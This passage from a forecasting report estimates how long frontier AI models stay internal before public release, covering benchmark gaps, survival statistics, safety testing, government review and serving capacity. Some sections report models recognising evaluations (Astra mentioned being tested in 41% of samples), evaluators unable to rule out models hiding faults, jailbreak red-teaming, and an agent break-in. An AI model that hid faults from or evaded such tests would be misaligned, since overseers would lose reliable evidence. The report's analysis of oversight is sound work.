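Other tests give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026, and by about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 8 to 10 months where the questions were private but only 4 to 6 where they were public. This may be because developers of open models tune them harder for the public tests. For the same reason, a developer comparing its internal model with a rival's public one should use private tests.

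To apply the method to an unreleased model, the forecaster substitutes the internal model for the closed one and the best public model for the open one. Mythos Preview is a good example. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which have the same weights according to their *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners, while Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

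Fable 5 probably gave the public at least Mythos Preview's ability in ordinary programming. It was released 105 days after staff got the first early version of Mythos Preview in February, and 63 days after partners got the model in April. The true gap is probably between those two figures, because Mythos Preview improved between February and April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* found that an early internal checkpoint was much weaker at cybersecurity than the version partners received. Measuring the April version's ability from the February date would therefore overstate the gap.

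The release of Fable 5 closed the gap between internal use and public access for one ability, but not for cybersecurity. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a cybersecurity request, they pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8, so Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on those tasks. On tests of writing exploits (programs that attack a software flaw), Mythos 5 scored far above Opus 4.8 but only modestly above Mythos Preview.

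When no public model has caught up yet, a forecaster can use the trend in benchmark scores to estimate when one will. Epoch AI put the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity scores since early 2025, which suggests that a typical frontier model would match it in about November 2026. But GPT-5.5 was already two to three months ahead of the trend, so at least one rival was likely to match Mythos Preview sooner. Epoch AI also warns that its data leave out the strongest models that closed developers keep to themselves. Measured gaps between open and closed models are therefore likely to be too short.

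The gap in ability can also grow while the lag stays the same. If the best internal model improves by one index point a month and the public waits three months, the public is three points behind. If progress then becomes 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, the same wait leaves the public 5.7 points behind.

### Public traces of unreleased models

Outsiders sometimes see an unreleased model's output before they can use the model. The clearest examples from 2026 are the mathematical proofs that Mills described on 24 November, including one of the Riemann hypothesis.

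A proof is unusually good evidence of ability because others can check it without access to the model. It also shows that the ability existed by the time the proof was produced, though it may have existed months earlier. If a model produced a proof by 24 November and the first public model able to do comparable work came out on 24 March 2027, the gap for that ability would be at least four months.

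"Comparable work" is harder to define. A published proof might be the one success in thousands of attempts, or an expert might have steered the model past its mistakes. A public model given the same help might also succeed, in which case part of the apparent gap comes from differences in elicitation. The system that found the proof may also be too slow or expensive to sell, so the developer might instead release a model that is worse at mathematics but better at the other tasks customers need.

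Traces like these are most useful for showing that a model exists. Epoch AI's data include Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, published on 8 May 2026 and marked "Unreleased", with no index score. A forecaster could add it to a list of systems not yet released, but could not compare its capabilities with those of other models on the index.

### Counting the models still waiting

A forecaster who averages the lag between internal use and release only for released models will usually underestimate it, because the slowest models are still unreleased. A model that is unreleased when the forecaster collects the data is a censored observation, meaning that its final lag is unknown but must be longer than the time since its internal use began.

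Suppose a developer has built six models. It released four after 2, 3, 5 and 7 months of internal use. The other two are still unreleased, one after 4 months and the other after 6. The median for the four released models is 4 months, which is too low as an estimate for all six. Treating the two unreleased models as if they had come out today gives a median of 4.5 months, which is still too low.

The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, includes the unreleased models for as long as they have been waiting. At each release, it asks what share of the models still waiting at that point came out. The estimated share still unreleased after time t is:

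> S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every release time up to t

Here n is the number of models still waiting just before a release time, and d is the number that came out then. For the six models, the calculation is:

| Month | Waiting just before | Released | Share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 67% × 2/3 = 44% |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

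Between months 3 and 5, the number of models still waiting falls from four to three without a release, because the first unreleased model has been observed only up to month 4. The second has been observed only up to month 6, so it drops out after that. The share still unreleased first falls below half at month 5, so the estimated median gap is 5 months.

The same table also gives a forecast for a model that is still unreleased after some months. The share still unreleased is 67% after month 4 and 44% after month 5, so a model unreleased after month 4 has about a one in three chance (1 − 44/67) of being released by the end of month 5.

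The one-in-three figure is based on three models, one of which was released. The usual formula gives the 44% estimate a standard error of 22 percentage points, so the data are compatible with almost any share. The drop to zero at month 7 is no more reliable. It occurs only because the model observed for longest was eventually released, which doesn't establish that every model comes out within seven months.

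Some researchers leave out unfinished cases. In a study of how long AI chips remain in use for training frontier models, Epoch AI excluded any chip that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. This avoids treating a chip as retired too early, but it also discards information about how long the chip has already been in use. With only six models, leaving out two would remove a third of the sample.

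A forecaster cannot use the real cases in the table of lags directly in this calculation, because the lags are measured from different events. The forecaster would first have to choose one starting event and one kind of release, which would probably leave two or three usable cases per developer.

### When developers hold models back because they are dangerous

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that a model still unreleased after four months has the same prospects of release as any other model that was unreleased at that point. This is reasonable if the model is unreleased only because the developer finished it recently. The assumption fails if the developer is holding the model back because it is dangerous.

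Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Gaps between internal use and release for models without such abilities are weak evidence of how long a hold like that will last.

Suppose both unreleased models in the example are too dangerous to release and never come out. Four models were unreleased after month 4, and only one of them comes out by month 5, so the chance was one in four, not one in three. More seriously, the method predicted that every model would be out by month 7, but a third of them will never be released.

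But dangerous models aren't always delayed for long. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it critical in cybersecurity, and Anthropic released Fable 5 about two months after giving partners Mythos Preview. A forecaster should record why each model is waiting and analyse models on a safety hold separately. Their release depends on when the developer finishes particular safeguards or changes its mind, and the number of months already waited may have little effect on either.

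There are few past cases to learn from. thezvi wrote in *Claude Mythos* that Mythos was the first model since GPT-2, in 2019, that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. That count can't include models that developers used internally and never disclosed, so public records make release look more certain than it is.

### Models that never come out

Pistillo points out that a company's exclusive use of a model can be temporary or permanent. Anthropic, for instance, never meant to release Model 2. A forecast should allow for this by giving the model some chance, q, of never coming out:

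> Share still unreleased at time t = q + (1 − q) × S(t)

In this formula, S(t) is the share of eventually released models that are still unreleased at time t. Suppose a forecaster gives a new model a 20% chance of never being released. If it is released, the chance of release is 50% within three months, 90% within six, and 100% within nine.

| Months already waited | Chance that it never comes out | Chance of release in the next three months |
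|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 6 | 71% | 29% |

After three months without a release, the chance that the model never comes out has risen, and so has the chance that it comes out soon. If it does come out, it will probably do so soon. After six months, the developer has probably shelved it. A forecaster who left out q, and so assumed that the model would eventually be released, would at that point have been certain of a release within the next three months.

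The data rarely show what q should be, because a model that will never come out looks exactly like one that will come out next year. The developer's statements are more useful. q should be close to 100% for a model it calls exploratory and very low for one it has promised to customers.

Developers also abandon models for ordinary reasons. When a company releases a better model every few months, one that has gone unreleased for half a year may no longer be worth selling. The forecaster should record such a model as abandoned on the date its successor replaces it, because counting it as still awaiting release would imply that it could still come out.

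### Whether developers will keep research-capable models

The models that are best at AI research may be the least likely ever to be released, because they are worth the most to the company that built them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and most of the others were academics.

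Twenty of them gave a clear answer on whether companies would publicly deploy models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company, government or the version of the model. The 17 of 25 reported in the abstract held a broader expectation, that companies or governments would increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

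The most common argument for secrecy, made in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. In ten interviews, participants cited limited computing power, since chips that serve customers cannot also run experiments. One participant suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries. In six interviews, participants worried that the ability would spread, for example if rivals trained their own models on the outputs.

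The main argument against expecting secrecy was that companies need money, which also came up in ten interviews. A startup founder thought that people overrate the chance of secrecy, since the companies need to raise perhaps another $20 billion every year and investors want to see revenue grow. Participants in seven interviews thought that governments might stop companies from keeping such models to themselves. Others mentioned leaks and the industry's habit of boasting.

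The interviews are better evidence of the reasons on each side than of the odds. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, and many of them had published on self-improving AI or were recommended by other participants. Field and colleagues also used Claude to sort the answers into categories. Ten out of 20 therefore doesn't imply a 50% chance that a given model stays private, but it is a good reason not to set q near zero for a model that is unusually good at research.

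Some participants expected companies to sell weaker versions and keep the full abilities for themselves. One described a company that trains a large model, never releases it, and uses it to train cheaper ones for customers. Under the rule suggested earlier for which descendants count, releasing those cheaper models would not count as releasing the original.

Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 in June 2026. The public model has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic added classifiers that detect work on developing frontier language models, such as building systems for pretraining, and pass those requests to an older Opus model. Anthropic said it did this to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. The lag between internal use and release ended on 9 June for most customers, but continued for anyone who wanted the model's help to build a competing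 one.

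## Counting the safety tests and approvals still to come

A forecaster who relies only on past gaps between internal use and release has to treat that period as a single block of time. Dividing it into steps lets the forecaster consider which ones the developer has already finished. For example, if two models are both six weeks old, one may have passed all its safety tests while the other has just failed one.

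Developers work in different orders, and not every step applies to every model, but most frontier models go through some version of these:

| Step | What starts it | What ends it | What it can overlap with | What a developer can do in a hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal risk assessment | Staff have a checkpoint close to the final one | Staff assign the model a risk level | Further training, outside testing | Reuse results from a similar or stronger model |
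| Outside testing | The developer gives testers access | The testers report, or launch day arrives | Almost everything else | Shorten it or leave it out |
| Building and attacking safeguards | The developer expects a dangerous ability | Attackers stop finding serious weaknesses | Outside testing, a limited release | Reuse old safeguards, or block more requests than necessary |
| Retraining after a failure | A test reveals a fault in the model | A new checkpoint passes the repeated tests | Work on filters and monitoring | Block the behaviour with a filter |
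| Executive decision | Safety staff deliver their findings | Leaders approve, restrict or refuse the release | Launch preparations | Decide the same day |
| US government review | The developer offers access | The agreed period ends | Outside testing, work on safeguards | Decline, because the review is voluntary |
| Regional legal clearance | The developer plans to sell in the region | Its lawyers accept the remaining risk | Every other step | Release elsewhere first |

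Because the steps overlap, adding their lengths together would overestimate the wait.

### Internal assessment and the decision to release

The internal assessment comes first because the risk level determines how much work follows. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches the critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI's rules require safeguards even for internal use.

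Some of these tests have a minimum length because the model needs time to work. In one OpenAI test, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser. Experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. More staff could have run other tests at the same time but could not have shortened those 41 hours.

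A developer can skip tests for a model that is weaker than one it has already assessed. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6 Luna. Luna scored below the older GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for "high" biological and chemical risk, so OpenAI did not test it separately for "critical" risk, the next level up. OpenAI also reused the safeguards from GPT-5.6. A smaller version of a released model will probably need much less time than a model with new abilities.

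Executives can't decide on a release until they have the evidence, but they can then decide quickly. For Astra, OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, a safety advisory group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided. Leaders can also approve a narrower release than they planned.

Outsiders rarely see how close a decision is, so a company's refusal to give a release date is weak evidence of a long wait. OpenAI still declined to give a date two days before Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

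### How long outside testers get

Developers often state in a system card how long outside testers had with a model. miclchen collected many of these statements, along with testers' own accounts. The table below adds the figure for Astra from OpenAI and converts each period into working days.

| Model | Tester | Testing period | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Three weeks, starting in July 2025 | About 15 |
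| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | Two weeks in November 2025 | About 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, a government body | Eight days from 13 November 2025 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days in early 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks | 2 to 9 April 2026 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | Three days in 2026 | 3 at most |

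The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, allows more time. It describes at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The testing of GPT-5 came closest to this period. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but it shared preliminary results on the 17th of those days. Apollo's time with Astra was at most 15% of the period in the Code.

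Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers say they now get far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. But the published figures do not show a steady decline. METR had only six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and seven with GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Many developers publish no figure, so the true trend could be better or worse.

A short testing period reflects when the developer wanted to launch rather than how long the tests needed. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before the release. It expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic released the model without one. Apollo's testing time is therefore a censored observation, which gives only a lower limit on how long the work would have taken.

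Similarly, the UK institute did not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra during long tasks. Apollo found little misbehaviour, but did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because it had so little time and Astra so often recognised that it was being tested. At one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples.

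Publication dates also show that launches do not depend on finished outside reports. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives the report on GPT-5 the same date as the model's release. It dates the report on GPT-4o 7 August 2024, 86 days after OpenAI launched the model, though METR may have shared its main findings privately before publishing that report.

Testers have little power to ask for more time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing periods and limited access to this. Researchers often share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much each can use it, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of testing.

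More testing time would not answer every question. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR concluded that traditional pre-release evaluations could not rule out that later models had merely learned to hide their faults, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

Axios reported that some evaluators want outside testing during training because models can do harm before release. This would also leave less testing to do once the model is finished, so it could make the process safer without slowing it down.

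A forecaster should base the expected testing time on the periods the developer has recently allowed, usually a few days to three weeks. The minimum is zero if no law or contract requires outside tests. The Code's 20 business days are a better guide to how long a careful evaluation would take, but a developer may not plan to allow that much time.

### Building and attacking safeguards

A developer can start work on safeguards as soon as it suspects that a model will be dangerous, before the risk assessment is complete. Engineers train the model to refuse harmful requests and build filters around it. Testers, often called red-teamers, then look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past these protections. OpenAI thinks any such model probably has some jailbreaks that work on many kinds of request, so it aims to make them slow and difficult to find, and somebody has to decide when they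 are difficult enough.

Safety testing can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI says one part of the automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took about 200,000 chip-hours, measured in Nvidia A100 chips. That would take 1,000 chips a little over eight days, or 4,000 chips about two days if the work divides evenly. A developer can therefore shorten the search by moving chips from other work, though engineers still need time to fix the problems it finds.

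The search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks on software, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies also tested the safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

Safety work can continue during a limited release. OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026, and later said it had used this preview to test and strengthen the safeguards with partners and expert organisations before the general release. Selected partners may therefore get a model weeks before its safeguards are ready for the public.

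A developer in a hurry can also make the safeguards stricter than it would like. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned that the model's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and planned to adjust them later. Safeguards that distinguish security researchers from criminals need careful testing, so a developer can release the model to everyone else sooner by blocking both groups at first.

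### What a failed test restarts

A failed test causes more or less work depending on where the fault is. Suppose that on 10 April testers find a prompt that gets Heron to write malicious software. If the developer can fix this by improving a filter, it might spend five days on the filter and four repeating the attacks, and finish on 19 April. Most of the earlier results would still apply because the model itself has not changed.

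Retraining Heron would produce a new checkpoint. The week of training and two weeks of repeated tests would last until 1 May. The developer would have to retest the model's abilities as well as its refusals. The outside testers' results would apply only to the old checkpoint, unless the developer could show that the new one was nearly identical.

The repeated tests can fail too. If each two-week round of testing has a one in three chance of failing, the developer will need 1.5 rounds on average, or three weeks, not counting time for fixes. The first two rounds will both fail one time in nine, and testing will then take at least six weeks. A forecaster who allows for only one round will usually be right but will sometimes underestimate by a month or more.

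A developer can save time by not asking the original testers to check a fix. OpenAI fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and relied on other red-teamers to confirm that the final version blocked all the serious cybersecurity jailbreaks they had verified. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The fix may well have worked, but OpenAI released the model without the institute's confirmation.

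The best-documented delay is Astra's. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company stopped its frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before allowing it to resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. The pause affected some of Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in the break-in.

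On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might be critical in cybersecurity. That possibility triggered stricter rules, and the company began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. By 18 August some of Astra's training and evaluations met the new security requirements, but a significant number of Astra and other cyber-related workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first.

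A single finding had therefore reopened several steps. Engineers had to rebuild the model's training and testing environments, while other teams improved its refusals and monitoring. On one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September, 27 days after the decision of 7 August. The delay could have been longer than 27 days, because the earlier pause had already lost time, or shorter, because some of the later work would have been necessary anyway.

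Some of the paused work was not holding up the release. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, but that run was for future versions of Astra. A forecaster who read in mid-August that the run was on hold might have expected a wait of months, although the version intended for release was less than three weeks away. When a company pauses work, forecasters can check whether the model they are forecasting needs it.

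### Review by the US government

The US government tests some models before release, but no federal rule makes developers wait for its approval. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI that let it evaluate models early, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center had about a week each to evaluate Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

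President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asked for a more formal process. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

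The review can last at most 30 days and ends at the limited release, not the public one. It can overlap with other work. Heron's partners get access on 4 May, so a full 30-day review would start on 4 April, while the developer was still preparing the model. If the developer offered reviewers access that early, the review might not delay Heron. If it waited until Heron passed its last test on 1 May, the partners might not get access until 31 May.

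The order gave officials 60 days to design the process. Companies reviewed a draft at the White House on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that the government had no plans to publish it and that participation was voluntary. The plan exempts lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026). The White House finalised the plan in August but had still not released it on 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

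Outsiders therefore have to rely mainly on the June order to estimate how long a review might take. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or approval before release, so a developer can legally refuse the review and launch the model.

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Its four steps include strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor to check whether those controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

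Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text leaves open the possibility of making the steps law later, and Amodei said on the day that the mechanism for dealing with AI's risks was still under discussion. The steps concern how a company runs its safety work in general. An auditor's criticism could delay a particular model, but the accord sets no fixed delay that a forecaster could add to an estimate.

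A government request can change a release even when compliance is voluntary. OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and then began with a limited preview at the government's request, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). It expected to make the models generally available "in the coming weeks". Developers have good reasons to cooperate with a government that buys their products and could regulate them. A forecast of the expected time to deployment should therefore allow for government review, but an estimate of the minimum time can leave it out if the government has no objection to a faster release.

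### Legal clearance in Europe

A developer can finish every safety test and still leave out some countries at launch. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK.

The delays and non-releases total 68. Based on the percentages, about 41 were in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the total apparently counts a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

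The main legal obstacle was data protection, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Products that handle images, sound or live video seemed to face more difficulty than text-only products. The EU and UK have broadly similar laws, but GovAI thinks the EU enforced its laws more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models.

Delays in the EU vary by company and by product. Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases there, the highest rate of the four companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Europeans waited 71 days longer than Americans for the web app, but developers in the EU and the US got access through the paid API on the same day. A forecast that was right for one of these releases could therefore be more than two months off for the other.

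GovAI's data is less reliable on causes than on dates. Its researchers inferred the most likely reasons from public sources, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator when its product is also unfinished. Even where regulation was the main cause, there may have been others. The 68 cases also include both late releases and releases that never happened, so they can't be used to calculate an average delay.

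The dataset compares launch dates with those in the United States, so it would also miss a delay that a law caused everywhere. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied and became enforceable in August 2026, after that period ended. The finding is therefore weak evidence of how developers will behave now that they can be fined.

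More recent evidence also suggests that the older cases may be a poor guide. GovAI found no publicly released model that arrived late in the EU or UK during the first five months of 2026, although developers limited several models to selected organisations. It reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable and the trusted-access version of Mythos, and suggests that American security policy may now restrict European access more than European regulation does.

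For a model like Heron, legal clearance doesn't necessarily change the date of the first public release, because the developer can launch in the United States while its lawyers work on Europe. It matters if the question is about European users or a worldwide launch, and the forecaster should then check whether the developer has already released a similar product in those markets. A new text model in an existing app probably needs little new legal work, while a first product that records users' voices could need much more.

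## Working out whether there is enough computing capacity to serve users

Even after a model passes every safety test, its developer needs enough machines to run it, and serving the public takes far more of them than serving the developer's own staff. Suppose Heron's developer has 5,000 employees who each use a million tokens a day, fifty times as much as an ordinary customer. If each accelerator (a chip built to run AI models) handles 200 tokens a second, the staff need about 580 accelerators at busy times, while ten million ordinary customers need about 23,150. The developer could therefore use Heron internally for months before it had enough accelerators to offer the model in its app.

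### Size, memory and speed

Large models are expensive to serve partly because their weights have to fit in the accelerators' memory. A model with 6 trillion weights, at half a byte each, takes up 3 terabytes before it has processed any text. Eight accelerators with 192 gigabytes each have only 1.5 terabytes, which is too little for this model, while 72 have 13.8 terabytes.

Developers split a model this large among many chips, which must exchange data for every token. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* shows how much the links between the chips matter. DeepSeek R1 is an open-weight model made up partly of small networks called experts, and it uses only a few of them for each token. Because the experts sit on different chips, the chips exchange data about 120 times per token.

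Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 system links 72 chips, each of which can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others. B200 servers link only eight chips this way, and data moves between servers at 50 gigabytes a second per chip. When each user received 125 tokens a second, a chip in the NVL72 system did 4.4 times as much work as one in a B200 server.

Fast responses are also expensive, because a chip does the most work when it handles many users' requests together, which makes each user wait longer. Staff may tolerate a slow model, or the developer may give a few hundred researchers a fast one at a cost it could not accept for millions of customers.

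### The serving calculation

A forecaster can estimate how many accelerators a release needs with this formula:

> accelerators needed = users × tokens per user per day × peak factor ÷ (86,400 × tokens per second per accelerator)

There are 86,400 seconds in a day. The peak factor is demand at the busiest time divided by average demand.

Suppose 10 million people use 20,000 tokens each per day, peak demand is twice the average, and an accelerator handles 1,000 tokens a second. Users need 200 billion tokens a day, or 4.63 million a second at the peak, so the developer needs about 4,630 accelerators. If each accelerator handles only 200 tokens a second, the developer needs about 23,150. All these inputs are invented, and the formula leaves out the spare machines needed to cover breakdowns.

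A small share of heavy users can greatly increase the computing capacity needed, which a forecast based only on the number of users would miss. If 2% of the 10 million users run agents that each use a million tokens a day, total demand almost doubles, and the developer needs about 9,170 accelerators instead of 4,630.

Real demand can be much larger than in the example. According to kv.by's *DeepSeek ввела лимиты для бесплатных пользователей*, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model alone handled 59.2 trillion tokens in a week of November 2026. That is an average of about 98 million tokens a second, 42 times the average in the example.

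### Published throughput figures

SemiAnalysis' May 2026 measurements count input and output tokens together, so the figure for tokens per user must also include both. The table combines these measurements with the hypothetical demand of 4.63 million tokens a second.

| Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second per GB200 (groups of 72) | GB200s needed | Tokens per second per B200 (groups of 8) | B200s needed |
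|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14,125 | 330 | 12,292 | 380 |
| 75 | 9,379 | 490 | 6,968 | 660 |
| 125 | 4,130 | 1,120 | 941 | 4,920 |
| 200 | 432 | 10,720 | 332 | 13,940 |
| 250 | 186 | 24,890 | 193 | 23,990 |

A developer could need 330 accelerators or almost 25,000 to run the same model on the same type of chip, depending on how fast it wants the answers to be. Long inputs also reduce throughput. Wccftech reports that LMSYS, which develops software for running models, got about 226 tokens a second from each of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips in a long-context test. Both of the invented throughput figures are therefore plausible for some real workload.

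Adding memory can raise throughput more than proportionally. The GB300 has 50% more memory than the GB200, and SemiAnalysis found that this raised throughput by up to 2.83 times on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights.

Vendors' comparisons need more care. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia systems, reports that the new Vera Rubin NVL72 produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB200 NVL72 at one chosen speed. The ratio could be very different at another speed, just as the GB200's lead over the B200 disappears at 250 tokens a second.

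OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the company's own chip, Jalapeño, peaked at 19,641 tokens a second per kilowatt on DeepSeek R1, against 11,781 for the GB300. But the GB300 has twice the power rating, so it produced more tokens per chip, about 16,500 a second against 13,700. Jalapeño would suit a developer short of electricity, while the GB300 might suit one short of chips.

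According to OpenAI's figures, Jalapeño has roughly a hundred times the throughput per kilowatt of a GB300 when each user receives about 169 tokens a second. That comparison leaves out multi-token prediction, which produces several tokens at a time. Using this technique and shorter inputs, SemiAnalysis got a total of 826 tokens a second from the older GB200 at a similar speed per user. That is five times what OpenAI's comparison implies for a GB300.

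All these results are for open-weight models. OpenAI says Jalapeño's advantage was larger on its own frontier models but gives no figures. An outsider forecasting a closed model's release therefore has to assume a range of throughputs.

A model's price is a rough clue to how much computing capacity it needs. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, 60% less than for Mythos Preview. Fable 5 may have been cheaper to serve, but Anthropic may also have accepted a smaller profit.

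### Ways round a shortage

A developer without enough machines can reduce demand, find more machines or make the model run on less computing power. The times below are rough estimates, informed where possible by the cases that follow.

| Measure | Time needed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Limit use or pause sign-ups | Hours to days | Customers get less than they want |
| Charge more | Days to weeks | Many people cannot afford the model |
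| Serve selected customers first | Almost none for those customers | The public keeps waiting |
| Move machines from training | Days, or weeks if the machines need changes | The next model arrives later |
| Improve the serving software | Weeks to months | Gains are hard to predict |
| Train a smaller model to imitate the larger one | Weeks to months, plus new tests | The public gets a different model |

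OpenAI used several of these measures for Astra. Osmonbekov (2026), in *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*, reported that OpenAI first gave the model to a handful of business customers to gain time to add capacity. During the same limited release, OpenAI kept Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities for trusted testers, so a forecaster who looked only at safeguards would have missed one of the reasons the release was limited.

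Astra then reached paying users, and demand exceeded OpenAI's capacity. On 9 September its head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, warned that OpenAI might have to pause new subscriptions. The next day OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the Plus plan and put the most strain on its systems. Existing subscribers kept their access. OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* shows that it later reopened the plan with a lower allowance for most new subscribers and added a $500 plan. OpenAI has since given all $200 subscribers the same allowance for its coding and office-work tools.

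OpenAI paused sign-ups in November 2023. Its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts that year to about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, but demand grew too. A developer's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to whether it can serve a new model, and the forecaster needs to know how much of that capacity is free.

Anthropic relied more on price to manage demand. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks and then charge for each use until supply caught up with demand. It promised to restore normal subscription access "when sufficient capacity allows", according to Gizmodo. In July it decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive plans at half the usual limits. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was also cutting the usual limits by a third as a bonus period ended, so subscribers could use Fable 5 about a third as much as the bonus limits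 would have allowed.

Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, thought that competition from GPT-5.6 Sol had forced Anthropic to change its plan, and wondered whether it would have to cut back on training to free up enough machines. Rationing has lasted much longer than the original two weeks. Even after releasing Fable 5.2, Anthropic lets subscribers on its larger plans use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable models, and charges those on cheaper plans for each use.

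Pricing can also spread demand over the day. DeepSeek charges developers half as much at quiet times. If a similar discount lowered the peak factor in the example from 2 to 1.5, the model's developer would need about 3,470 accelerators instead of 4,630, without turning any users away.

Moving accelerators from training to serving users can shorten the minimum time more than the expected time. Suppose Heron's developer has 2,000 accelerators free on 1 May and adds 44 a day. If it needs 4,630, it will have enough on 30 June, the day before Heron reaches the app. If it interrupts a training run and moves 2,630 accelerators in four days, it will have enough on 5 May. But if each accelerator handles only 200 tokens a second, the developer will need 23,150 accelerators, and adding 44 a day will take almost 16 months.

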